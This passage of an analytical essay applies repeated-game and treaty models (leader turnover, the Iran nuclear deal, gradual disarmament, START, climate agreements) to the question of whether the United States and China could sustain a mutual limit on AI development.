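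A change of leader often changes less than people expect. Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (*Measuring change in source of leader support*, 2016) built a dataset that records whether new leaders rely on the same social groups as their predecessors or on different ones. It covers 2,412 leaders in 169 countries between 1919 and 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016).

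Leeds and Mattes (2022) used these data in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* to examine what happens when power passes to a leader with different supporters. They found that democratic institutions dampened the resulting policy changes in alliances, United Nations votes and economic sanctions, but that both democracies and nondemocracies were more likely to change trade policy. They concluded that, overall, democracies' foreign policies are no less stable than those of other states and often more consistent.

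An AI limit could resemble trade policy more than an alliance. It would hurt some companies and regions and help others, so a president with different supporters might have a strong reason to change it. Leeds thought that Brexit and some of Trump's first-term decisions might be exceptions to the historical pattern, and raised the possibility that polarization would make such changes more common (quoted in Rice University's *New Rice book*).

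A shift in the coalition behind a leader can also make cooperation possible. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* argues that such shifts are a fundamental factor in when rivalries end.

### Do autocracies plan further ahead?

An autocrat who expects to stay in power for a long time has a reason to care about distant results. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about taxation in 1993. A ruler who feels secure takes a moderate share every year and lets the economy grow, while one who fears a coup takes everything he can at once. An autocrat also has more to fear from losing power than a president does, since he may face prison, exile or death. His horizon therefore depends on how safe he thinks the coming years are, and the number of years he has already served is a poor measure of it.

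Even a secure autocrat has trouble making promises that outlast him. He can usually change policy without asking a court or an opposition party, and so can his successor. Within a month of Mao Zedong's death in September 1976, his successor Hua Guofeng arrested Mao's closest political allies. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping had overtaken Hua and begun to open the economy. An autocrat can also reverse himself. China maintained its "zero-Covid" policy for nearly three years, then abandoned most of it within weeks in December 2022.

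Unconstrained successors can also help restraint. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985. The next, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in December 1987 to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. In 1982, a rival could not have predicted that agreement from Leonid Brezhnev's long tenure.

A long horizon can also make a government less willing to bind itself. Daniel Blake's *Thinking Ahead* (2013) studied bilateral investment treaties, in which governments promise to protect foreign investors and often let those investors take them to arbitration. Governments with longer time horizons tended to negotiate treaties that left them more freedom over domestic policy. They expected to be in office when the restrictions became a problem, whereas a government with a short horizon could leave that problem to its successors. This resembles Fearon's finding that patient states bargain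 harder. A Chinese leader who expected to govern for another decade might keep to an AI limit more reliably than an American president, but insist on looser terms before signing it.

By the same logic, instability can make treaties more attractive. In Harstad and Kessler's *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, politicians want future governments to be prudent but are tempted to overspend when they hold power. A treaty lets them bind their successors. More countries sign when politics is unstable and polarized, especially if the policy has limited effects abroad. AI does not meet that last condition well, and a treaty can bind a successor only if leaving it has serious drawbacks.

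### How turnover ended the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and stockpile no more than 300 kg. President Obama had 18 months left in office. He treated the deal as a political commitment and did not ask the Senate to approve it as a treaty, which would have required Republican votes that he did not have.

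In March 2015, before the Iran nuclear deal was concluded, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, 28 months after its main limits took effect, and restored sanctions. He did so although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was meeting its nuclear commitments.

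Iran waited about a year before responding. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Restraint broke down much as it does under grim trigger, except that the first side to leave did so openly.

A new leader can change a state's payoffs as well as its horizon. Trump thought the Iran deal was bad because its limits expired and it did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. In the repeated game, his R was lower than Obama's, so his withdrawal does not show that he cared less about the future. A leader who values mutual restraint at 1, no more than mutual racing, will abandon a limit however patient he is.

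McGillivray and Smith's model would predict a fresh start under the next president. Joe Biden took office in January 2021 wanting to restore the deal, and indirect talks began that April, but they failed. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden could not give. He had a clean record, but Iran also had to consider who would follow him. The model also assumes that a leader who has been removed never comes back, but Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that June.

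Political Science Now's *Re-election and Renegotiation* lists the Iran deal among recent agreements exposed to elections. It describes a model in which one government may be replaced during negotiations, and any agreement it has already made becomes the starting point for the next government. The threat of turnover can cause talks to fail, but it can also strengthen them. For instance, a foreign government that expects a more hostile successor may prefer to settle with the current government.

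### The calendars in Washington and Beijing

Trump cannot run again, because the Twenty-second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. He therefore fits the last-term category in Conconi and colleagues' table. The Congress elected on 3 November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027 and will sit for almost all of the rest of his term.

A treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so an AI treaty would need support from both. That support would make the next president more likely to keep the treaty, but it would not prevent him from leaving. The Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty, and presidents have done it alone. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived five changes of president before George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without a Senate vote. Congress can try to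 make withdrawal harder. In 2023 it passed a law, still untested in court, that forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or abandon treaties, but the Communist Party controls the committee. China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and the more powerful post of party leader never had one. The party's next congress is due in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74. Another five-year term would keep him in charge until 2032, well into the next American presidency, so the two countries would be unlikely to change leaders at the same time.

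Xi has not publicly designated a successor. If he named one, foreign governments could start to judge what would follow him. But an heir would also attract supporters who might want him in power sooner, so autocrats often put off the choice. An heir from within the party would be the kind of new autocrat under whom disputes escalated most often in Wu, Licht and Wolford's study. The same study's findings suggest that a Democrat would be the riskier successor in Washington.

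The table shows how likely the president must be to keep the limit at each inauguration (s) for restraint to survive the year before, when the temptation to cheat is greatest. It assumes that each round lasts a year, the payoffs are the usual ones, impatience is 5% a year and inaugurations come every four years. A president who doesn't keep the limit leaves it openly, and both states race from then on.

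| Hazard from everything else, per year | Lowest chance that the next president keeps the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 76% |

Restraint can survive even if the next president will probably abandon it, as long as little else threatens the relationship, because the years gained if he keeps it are worth so much. If AI or a crisis may end the relationship soon, each state needs much more confidence that the next leader will keep it.

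Very short AI timelines also make the succession less important, because states would expect to play most of the game against the present leader. In December 2026, a government that assumed an AGI hazard of 0.6 a year would see only a 28% chance of reaching January 2029 without AGI. At a hazard of 0.03 a year, the chance is 94%, and the views of future leaders matter far more.

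## Can small stages keep the temptation to cheat low?

The two states could phase in a limit rather than adopt it all at once, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one stage. The economist Thomas Schelling described this approach in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second will be tempted to back out, so neither wants to pay first. If they make many small contributions instead, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one contribution at a time.

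### Five steps instead of one

Suppose that cheating on a whole agreement gains a state 10 but ends future cooperation worth 4. The state cheats at once. If the rivals instead divide the agreement into five equal steps, cheating at any one step gains only 2 and still ends cooperation worth 4, so the state complies at every step.

This works only if cooperation worth at least 2 continues after the fifth step. If nothing follows, the agreement unravels by backward induction, however many steps it has. The states can avoid this by continuing their relationship afterwards, through trade, inspections or further treaties, or by using a series of ever-smaller steps with no last one.

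Lockwood and Thomas (2002) worked out how fast such steps can shrink in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*. In their model, two players can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it, much as a state cannot easily rebuild a complex weapon after destroying it. If one player skips a step, the other can respond only by taking no further steps. This threat works only if there are always more steps to come, so the players cannot do everything at once.

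Suppose each unit of disarmament costs a state 1 a round and benefits its rival by 2. When δ is 0.5 or less, the states never start. When δ is higher and the steps shrink at a steady rate, each step must be at least 0.5/δ times the size of the one before. If the steps shrank any faster, too little future disarmament would remain to deter a state from skipping one. The table shows the fastest schedule that meets this condition, as shares of full disarmament.

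| δ | First step | Total after five steps | Total after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 95% | 99.7% |

With the same costs and benefits, grim trigger also requires a δ of 0.5, so states here need just as much patience when they move in small steps. The small steps let patient states complete an irreversible exchange that they could not make all at once.

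Even patient states may stop short of full disarmament. If the last reductions bring only slight benefits, skipping them becomes too tempting. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, states with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 complete only four-fifths of the disarmament. The outcome is worse when a large benefit arrives only on completion. In another example, the benefit of a rival's disarmament jumps from 1 to 2 at the very end, and the players never fully disarm, however patient they are. An AI ban that protected nobody until the last secret laboratory closed would have the same problem.

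### Steps that a state can undo

A state can switch idle chips back on, but it can't restore a destroyed missile. If cheating lets a state take back everything it gave up earlier, the temptation in the five-step example grows from 2 at the first step to 4 at the second and 6 at the third. From the third step on, it exceeds the 4 that the state would lose by cheating.

Once a cap on computing power is fully in force, the two states are in the ordinary repeated game, and each needs a discount factor δ of at least δ*, however gradually they phased the cap in.

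Reversible steps also help the victim of cheating, because it can retaliate by withdrawing its own concessions. Lockwood and Thomas found that a small amount of reversibility makes cooperation easier, since the stronger punishment outweighs the greater temptation to cheat. Their result assumes that the victim can still respond effectively, so for AI it would help if states could restart quickly in the open but not in secret. For example, they might store surplus chips at home under seals that alert both governments when broken.

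Schelling also noticed a further problem with small steps. If the only available punishment is a large one, a rival can break an agreement bit by bit without any single breach seeming worth punishing. Washington would probably not abandon an entire AI limit because one Chinese data centre was 3% over the cap. Smaller punishments therefore have to be available too, such as letting the other side exceed the cap by the same amount.

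### Finding out what a rival is like

Small steps also mean that a government loses less if its rival turns out to be untrustworthy. At δ = 0.8, a government starting with a full limit needed at least a one-in-seven chance that its rival would cooperate. Suppose instead that the limit covers only a tenth of the stakes in the first round and all of them afterward. Trusting a rival that always races now loses 0.1 instead of 1, while trusting a cooperative one gains 7.8, so the government needs only about a one-in-80 chance that its rival will cooperate.

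A cleverer rival would behave well during the trial and cheat once the stakes rose. A state with a δ of 0.4 is too impatient to keep the full limit, but it would pass up a small gain from cheating this year for one ten times larger next year. It would cheat at once only if the stakes grew by less than 25% a round. Getting from a tenth of the stakes to the full amount would then take at least 11 rounds.

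In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) studied partners who don't know whether they can trust each other. They set the stakes of their relationship together, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. Starting small was the only equilibrium that passed a strong test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson (2002) examined the most efficient equilibria. In these too, the stakes generally start small and grow, and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

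The US–China incident channel and the understanding on military decisions may be too small as first steps to reveal much about either government's intentions. A government that planned to break a future AI cap would have little reason to break either of them now. Each government would learn more about its rival from a more demanding step, such as letting foreign inspectors into one large data centre.

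### Disarming by degrees

States may also be able to disarm without a repeated game if they can visibly bind themselves. In *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017), players take turns giving up some of their options and then play a single game with whatever remains. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, disarmament fails if one player entirely gives up the option to race, because the other would rather race and collect 4 than follow.

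The first state can solve this by keeping a way to retaliate. Suppose that retaliating against a rival that races leaves each side with only 0.5. Once the first state has given up racing, retaliation is its best response to a rival that races. The rival therefore does better by giving up racing too, and each side gets 3. For example, Washington might stop large training runs but keep the power to cut off chip exports.

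The other solution is to disarm gradually, with each side repeatedly lowering the share of its resources that it may devote to racing. The process would unravel if both sides knew which cut was the last, so Deng and Conitzer end it at random. If there is a 10% chance of stopping after each cut, both sides keep cutting as long as no cut removes more than 63% of what remains.

Small stages can fail when the payoff for racing alone is large. If that payoff were 12 instead of 4, two states that had each disarmed halfway could expect 4 on average by stopping there, compared with 3 from full disarmament, so neither would want to continue. The calculation leaves out any danger that half-armed racing poses to both states, which would lower the payoff from stopping halfway.

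Their follow-up, *Disarmament Games with Resource* (2018), let players give up resources instead of options. When players could give up fractions of a resource, they could reach every desirable outcome. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) describes a similar constraint on promised payments, because players who commit too much at once leave themselves vulnerable.

### How real reductions went

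The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991. It took effect in December 1994 and set three deadlines.

| Date | Missile launchers and bombers | Warheads under the treaty's counting rules |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990, American arsenal | 2,246 | 10,563 |
| September 1990, Soviet arsenal | 2,500 | 10,271 |
| Limit from December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
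| Limit from December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| Limit from December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

The United States and Russia both met the final limits on time, even though the Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing. The last cut in warheads was the largest, whereas the steps in Lockwood and Thomas's model shrink over time. Both sides still complied, partly because their relationship continued, with inspections until 2009. Each side also kept thousands of warheads, so skipping the last cut would not have brought a decisive advantage.

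The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, went less smoothly. States had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous stocks within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and everything within ten. They could extend the last deadline by up to five years. Russia did not reach 1% until 2003. By the extended deadline in April 2012, the United States had destroyed about 90% and Russia about 62%. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

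The other members stayed in the convention despite these delays. In December 2011 they asked late countries for more reports and new completion dates instead of penalising them. They could safely be lenient because inspectors knew where the remaining weapons were, and the delays came largely from high costs and local opposition to incinerators. Ageing shells awaiting destruction also gave their owners little advantage.

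A similar delay under an AI limit could be much more dangerous. If China took an extra year to move its chips to inspected sites, it could use them to train models in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a country six months behind needs about a year to overtake a leader that has stopped.

A state can complete every stage of an agreement while keeping part of its arsenal outside it. The convention's schedule could cover only the weapons that states declared. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had removed the last of them by June 2014, yet international investigators concluded that the Syrian air force used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

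### Does AI come in small pieces?

Chips, computing power and training runs come in amounts that negotiators can divide as finely as they like, but the resulting capabilities may not divide as neatly. The table shows two ways to split a total temptation of 10.

| Stage | Value spread evenly | One stage crosses a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
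| 5 | 2 | 0.5 |

If future cooperation is worth 4, cooperation holds at every stage in the middle column but fails at the fourth stage in the last column. Splitting that stage further won't help if one small breach can still bring most of the gain of 8. As with a peak in the stakes, both governments may foresee the failure and stop cooperating earlier. They could avoid this by agreeing to stay at stage three.

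The same is true in the breakout formula. With W = 10 and a breakout probability q of 20%, restraint required a δ of at least 0.91. If smaller steps cut T, the immediate payoff from a breach, from 5 to 3, it would equal the payoff from mutual restraint, and even an impatient state would hold back. But once q exceeds 22%, restraint still fails at any δ. Small stages can raise this 22% limit only if they also reduce what a state gains from a successful breach, and they can keep q below the limit only if a smaller breach is less likely to succeed.

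People disagree about whether a small amount of computing power could be enough to win the whole prize. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expected researchers to discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another pointed out that if Washington and Beijing both had such a method, each could run it without the other knowing. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replied that sudden improvements that need far less computing power than the leading systems have been rare. That is a reason to think one is unlikely, but even a small chance can matter when the prize is very large.

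Verification also affects where governments can start. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and that they could verify some other agreements with existing hardware. One scheme involves installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a facility that both sides trust to check results without exposing secrets. If a stage takes effect before the equipment to check it is ready, even a small breach may go unanswered for a long time.

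### Plan A, stage by stage

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. The plan is a recommendation to governments, and it assumes that American leaders choose wisely while China follows its own interests.

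| Stage | What both countries do | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Declare their chips and move them to inspected sites | Hide some chips |
| During negotiations | Pause new training runs | Train in secret |
| Early 2030s | Resume training and raise a shared ceiling on capabilities together | Exceed the ceiling |
| From the mid-2030s | Stop at the level of top human experts and work on alignment | Go on to superintelligence |
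| About 2040 | Give AI they trust the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers | Seize an advantage beforehand |

The temptation to cheat at the first stage depends on how much a state can hide. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips using customer records and the locations of large data centres. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two governments could make this stage safer by exchanging lists of their chips' locations in batches, since a full declaration shows a rival where to attack.

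From the third stage on, the countries loosen the limit instead of tightening it. Each increase in the limit gives both of them better AI, and a state caught cheating would lose the next increase. Lockwood and Thomas's model has the same kind of incentive. The scenario's economy also roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and this growth makes continued cooperation more valuable.

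But each increase brings both countries closer to the threshold. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives a default path in which AI takes only two months to go from outperforming top experts to superintelligence. The plan would hold both countries just short of that step for several years. A breach would therefore be most tempting in the fourth stage, when the other side would have the least time to respond.

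Hidden chips would also be more useful by then. Suppose a secret project obtained an expert-level model and had 1.5% of the computing power behind the two-month estimate. The project would need about 11 years to reach superintelligence if progress were proportional to computing power, but only 16 months if progress rose with the square root of computing power. The plan advises against publishing the weights of leading models partly because secret projects could use them in this way.

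The plan relies on "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" to make an open breach less attractive. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country could quickly seize the data centres its rival had built nearby, so the owner would destroy the chips first. A state that broke the agreement would therefore lose much of the hardware it needed to win.

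This would help only if the owner destroyed its chips before training a decisive system on them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, argues that building so many data centres is a good idea only if verification and mutual destruction are both reliable, and if rapid growth in computing power has large benefits. Otherwise, a collapse of the agreement would leave the two countries racing with far more chips than they had when they signed it.

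After a final handover of the most dangerous weapons to trustworthy AI, neither government could easily cheat. Both would know this in advance, so each might see the months before the handover as its last chance to gain an advantage. A gradual transfer, with both countries giving up control of similar systems at the same time, would leave less to gain at the end.

### A lower ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would keep AI much further from the threshold. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence until people could build it safely, which might take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations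 and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt it soon, so it also proposes stages leading up to the full agreement.

With such a low ceiling, a small breach would be less likely to win the whole prize. If the stages began with the largest data centres and worked down to small clusters, each stage would remove less computing power than the one before, similar to Lockwood and Thomas's shrinking steps. The last clusters would be the hardest to find but, at first, also the least useful. Better algorithms would gradually make them more useful, so the agreement also restricts research.

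The low ceiling offers fewer rewards for complying. Under Plan A, a country that complies can expect better AI every year. Under MIRI's agreement, it mainly gets continued protection from a disaster, which matters little to a government that doesn't fear one. That government would need other benefits, such as access to existing AI services or relief from export controls, and its rival would have to be able to withdraw them after a breach.

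The AI Futures Project considers a long pause a serious alternative but thinks even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within about a decade. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties as a precedent. Russia suspended the last of them, New START, in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. Even so, the risk of collapse at an unknown date would undermine restraint less than a fixed end date would.

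## What do models of environmental agreements teach?

Economists have studied climate treaties for more than 30 years, and the problem is much like that of limiting AI. Greenhouse gases harm every country, nobody can force a sovereign state to emit less, and the benefits of cutting emissions arrive over decades. But a climate treaty needs many members, while an AI limit might start with two. Much of the climate research is therefore about which countries will join, which two-state models leave out.

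### Why treaties stay small or shallow

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled how countries decide whether to join a treaty. Members choose their emissions cuts together to maximise their combined benefit, while each non-member chooses the cuts that are best for itself. The treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

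The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of this model with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution avoided is worth 10 to every country, and the cost of cutting rises steeply as a country cuts more.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

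A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, so it is just willing to join. A fourth would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 by joining, so the treaty stops at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain. The only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members cut somewhat less, which hurts the leaver less than it saves by free-riding (enjoying the others' cuts without making its own).

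If only two countries shared the resource, each would get 800 by joining and 600 if either stayed out, so both would join.

Treaties can attract more members by demanding less of them. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) surveys models in which each member gives the other members' benefits a weight w, compared with 1 for its own. The largest stable coalition has 1 + 2/w members, which is three when w is 1 and 21 when w is 0.1. This may help explain why only 37 countries accepted binding cuts under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, while nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets members set their own targets. *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) found that voluntary transfers from members to non-members could also increase membership, from at most three countries to half of all countries.

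A treaty can also sustain cooperation among many countries if each has little to gain from it. Suppose cooperating costs a country 149 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) finds that as many as 150 countries can then sustain full cooperation, but each is only 1 better off than without a treaty. In the same model, far fewer countries can do so when the gains are large.

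### Why both sides may want to forgive

The same paper discusses a weakness of grim trigger that affects two countries as well as 200. Suppose China breaches an AI limit and both states are now supposed to race forever. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.8, racing is worth 5 to each state and a return to restraint is worth 15, so both would prefer to return to restraint. If China expects this, it can gain 5 from the breach and 3 in every later round, which is worth 17 after discounting, compared with 15 for complying.

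The threat is still credible in the ordinary sense, but governments that can meet can also agree not to carry it out. An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the two sides never both prefer to abandon the punishment it prescribes. Grim trigger fails this test, and so do punishments in which both sides race for a few rounds, because both sides would rather return to restraint immediately.

A penance strategy passes this test. The state that cheated holds back for one round while its victim races, and then both return to restraint. Eric van Damme studied the two-player case in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). The table compares the possible responses to a breach at δ = 0.8, when permanent compliance is worth 15.

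| Response to a breach | Cheat's total, including the breach | Victim's total after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Both race for ever | 9 | 5 |
| Victim forgives at once | 17 | 15 |
| Cheat does one round of penance | 14.6 | 17 |

The victim gets 5 during the penance and would get only 3 by forgiving, so it has no reason to renegotiate. The cheat gets 0, but if it races instead, it gets 1 and must still do the penance. The threat deters a breach if δ is at least 0.67, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger. A penance of two rounds lowers the threshold to about 0.58. A third round raises it to 0.69, because a less patient cheat would refuse to hold back for so long.

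Barrett uses a version called Getting-Even, in which a country that has cheated for 20 rounds must do 20 rounds of penance. He confirms that two sufficiently patient countries can always sustain full cooperation this way, but three may not be able to. Suppose a country that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 4 and raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 3. With two countries, a victim gets 3 by punishing the cheater and 2 by forgiving it. With three, each of the two victims still gets 3 by punishing, but forgiving restores full cooperation and gives each of them 5, so they would rather forgive. A US–China limit could therefore become harder to enforce if a third AI power joined it.

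### Making the punishment fit the breach

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, proposed a punishment that can sustain full participation by any number of countries. It changes how much each must contribute in the next period:

new obligation = target + multiplier × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

Suppose the United States and China each promise to leave 10 units of computing power unused, but China leaves only 6 unused. China's shortfall is 4 units, and the average shortfall of the two states is 2. Next year, each state's requirement changes by the difference between its shortfall and the average, times a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, China must leave 13 units unused and the United States only 7. If both comply, they return to 10 each. The required total is 20 during the punishment and after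 it, so the two governments would gain nothing jointly by cancelling the punishment. For identical states with discount factor δ, the multiplier has to be at least 1/δ, or 1.25 at δ = 0.8.

Heitzig and colleagues contrast this with the Kyoto rule, which added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its obligations in the next period. That rule would push total cuts above the efficient level, which would give every country a reason to renegotiate. A country could also escape the penalty by never meeting its obligations.

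Punishment in these models is proportionate, so a small mistake does little damage. But the models assume that every country's contribution becomes public after each period, and that trade in emission permits gives all countries the same marginal cost. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, so the two countries could not easily trade computing power as countries trade permits in the models.

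In *A Strategic Analysis of Global Warming*, Dutta and Radner (2002) modeled countries that each benefit from their own emissions but suffer from the total stock of gases, part of which survives from one period to the next. If countries threaten to answer a breach by returning to business as usual, they can sustain at least some cuts at any discount factor, and the best possible cuts if they are patient enough. With the paper's baseline figures, the best outcome required Russia to cut its emissions by 39%, but the threat could sustain a Russian cut of only 20%.

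The strongest punishment in their model has two stages. First, the other countries emit more than under business as usual for one period, which hurts everyone. The offender's quota then falls permanently, which compensates the others for the bad period. Their later paper, *Self-enforcing climate-change treaties*, used a model with 184 countries to estimate how much countries could gain from such a treaty.

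Impatient states can also choose a weaker limit. In the simplest repeated game in Harstad's survey, countries can sustain the ideal cut if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Below that, they can sustain a fraction 2δ of it. At δ = 0.4 they manage 80% of the ideal cut and get 96% of the net benefit, because the last units cost almost as much as they are worth. At δ = 0.2 they manage 40% of the cut and get 64% of the net benefit. An AI cap could follow the same pattern if the danger grew smoothly with computing power, but a weaker cap would be of little use if the danger came mainly from one training run that the cap still allowed.

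### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined. It restricts trade between members and non-members, so staying out is costly. According to Barrett, the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. The treaty still had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members.

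Kyoto had no comparable way to deter free-riding. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was clearly going to miss its target. An AI limit would resemble Montreal if each government thought exceeding the limit was too dangerous even when its rival did, and would be more like Kyoto if each mainly wanted the other to hold back.

Trade sanctions may be hard to copy. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett preferred separate, linked agreements on individual gases. Governments could likewise negotiate separate AI agreements on military decisions, incident reports and training runs, so that a dispute over one would not end the others.

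Barrett and Harstad disagree about whether it is harder to keep countries in a treaty or to stop them from cheating. In Barrett's 1998 paper, a treaty that can deter countries from leaving will also deter them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. Harstad thinks cheating is arguably harder to prevent, because other countries can respond as soon as one refuses to join, but they keep their promises to a secret cheat until they find out. Barrett assumes that discount rates are close to zero, so a short delay hardly matters. Harstad's view fits AI better, since a breach could go unanswered for months while the cheat's capabilities grew.

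### How long should an agreement last?

Countries may invest too little in clean technology if they expect to renegotiate soon. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it for deeper cuts next time. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A long agreement reduces it, because countries keep the benefits of their investments for longer before the next negotiation.

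Battaglini and Harstad (2016) showed in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* that the hold-up problem can also make countries more willing to join. The coalition signs a long agreement if every expected member joins, but if one stays out, the rest may sign a short agreement in the hope that it joins next time. Investment falls in the meantime, which also hurts the absent country and so makes free-riding less attractive. In Harstad's version with δ = 0.9, as many as 21 countries can join if the marginal cost of clean energy rises as fast as the marginal value of energy use falls, but at most four can join if the cost rises twice as fast.

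A short AI agreement could encourage both countries to stockpile chips before the next talks, if negotiators based the new cap on the chips each country already had. A ten-year cap would reduce that incentive, but it might be badly out of date after one year. Harstad finds that the best length for an agreement is shorter when the future is more uncertain and longer when the hold-up problem is worse.

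He also describes how the parties can avoid much of this trade-off by keeping the old commitments in force until they agree on new ones, so a failed negotiation does not end the limit. The two governments could then review an AI cap every few months without creating a known last round, and either could refuse an increase it thought unsafe.

### Technology that makes compliance credible

In *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019) studied countries that are too impatient for the folk theorems to guarantee the best outcome. In each period the countries invest in technology and then decide how much to emit. The best agreement they can sustain requires them to invest more in green technology than would otherwise be efficient, because a country with plenty of renewable energy gains less by burning coal. It also requires them to invest less in brown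 technology, such as drilling equipment, which makes emitting more attractive. The countries that care least about climate change need the most green technology, since they are the most tempted to cheat.

The closest equivalent to green technology would be AI that provides most of the benefits of a forbidden model and stays within the limit. If medical and industrial systems like this lowered T from 5 to 4, δ* would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Idle chips and half-finished data centres would be closer to brown technology, but states also need some spare capacity to make their threat to race credible. Harstad describes a similar problem in climate policy, where a country that has invested heavily in renewables may no longer find it worthwhile to punish others by emitting more.

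Harstad and colleagues' most controversial result, by their own account, is that countries should also invest less in adapting to climate change, because a well-protected country has less to fear if cooperation collapses. The same reasoning counts against making societies more resilient to a rival's AI, since defences make open racing more bearable and so raise P. But defences can also lower the breakout probability q, which has no counterpart in the climate model. If better defences raised P from 1 to 1.5 but cut q from 20% to 5%, with W still at 10, the δ that restraint requires would fall from 0.91 to 0.65.

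### Does it help to know where the danger lies?

Climate change may cross a threshold beyond which the damage suddenly becomes catastrophic. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* showed that treaties can sustain the efficient outcome when countries can coordinate to avoid crossing such a threshold.

An AI example shows why it matters whether states know where the threshold for disaster lies. Suppose each of two states could exceed an agreed limit by 50 units of computing power. Each unit is worth 1 to the state that uses it, and each state would lose 60 in a disaster. In the middle column, both states know that disaster strikes just above the limit. In the last column, it is equally likely to strike at any point in the first 80 units above the limit.

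| What a state does | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, as its rival does | 0 | 0 |
| Exceeds the limit alone | −10 | 12.5 |
| Exceeds the limit, as its rival does | −10 | −10 |
| Holds back while its rival exceeds the limit | −60 | −37.5 |

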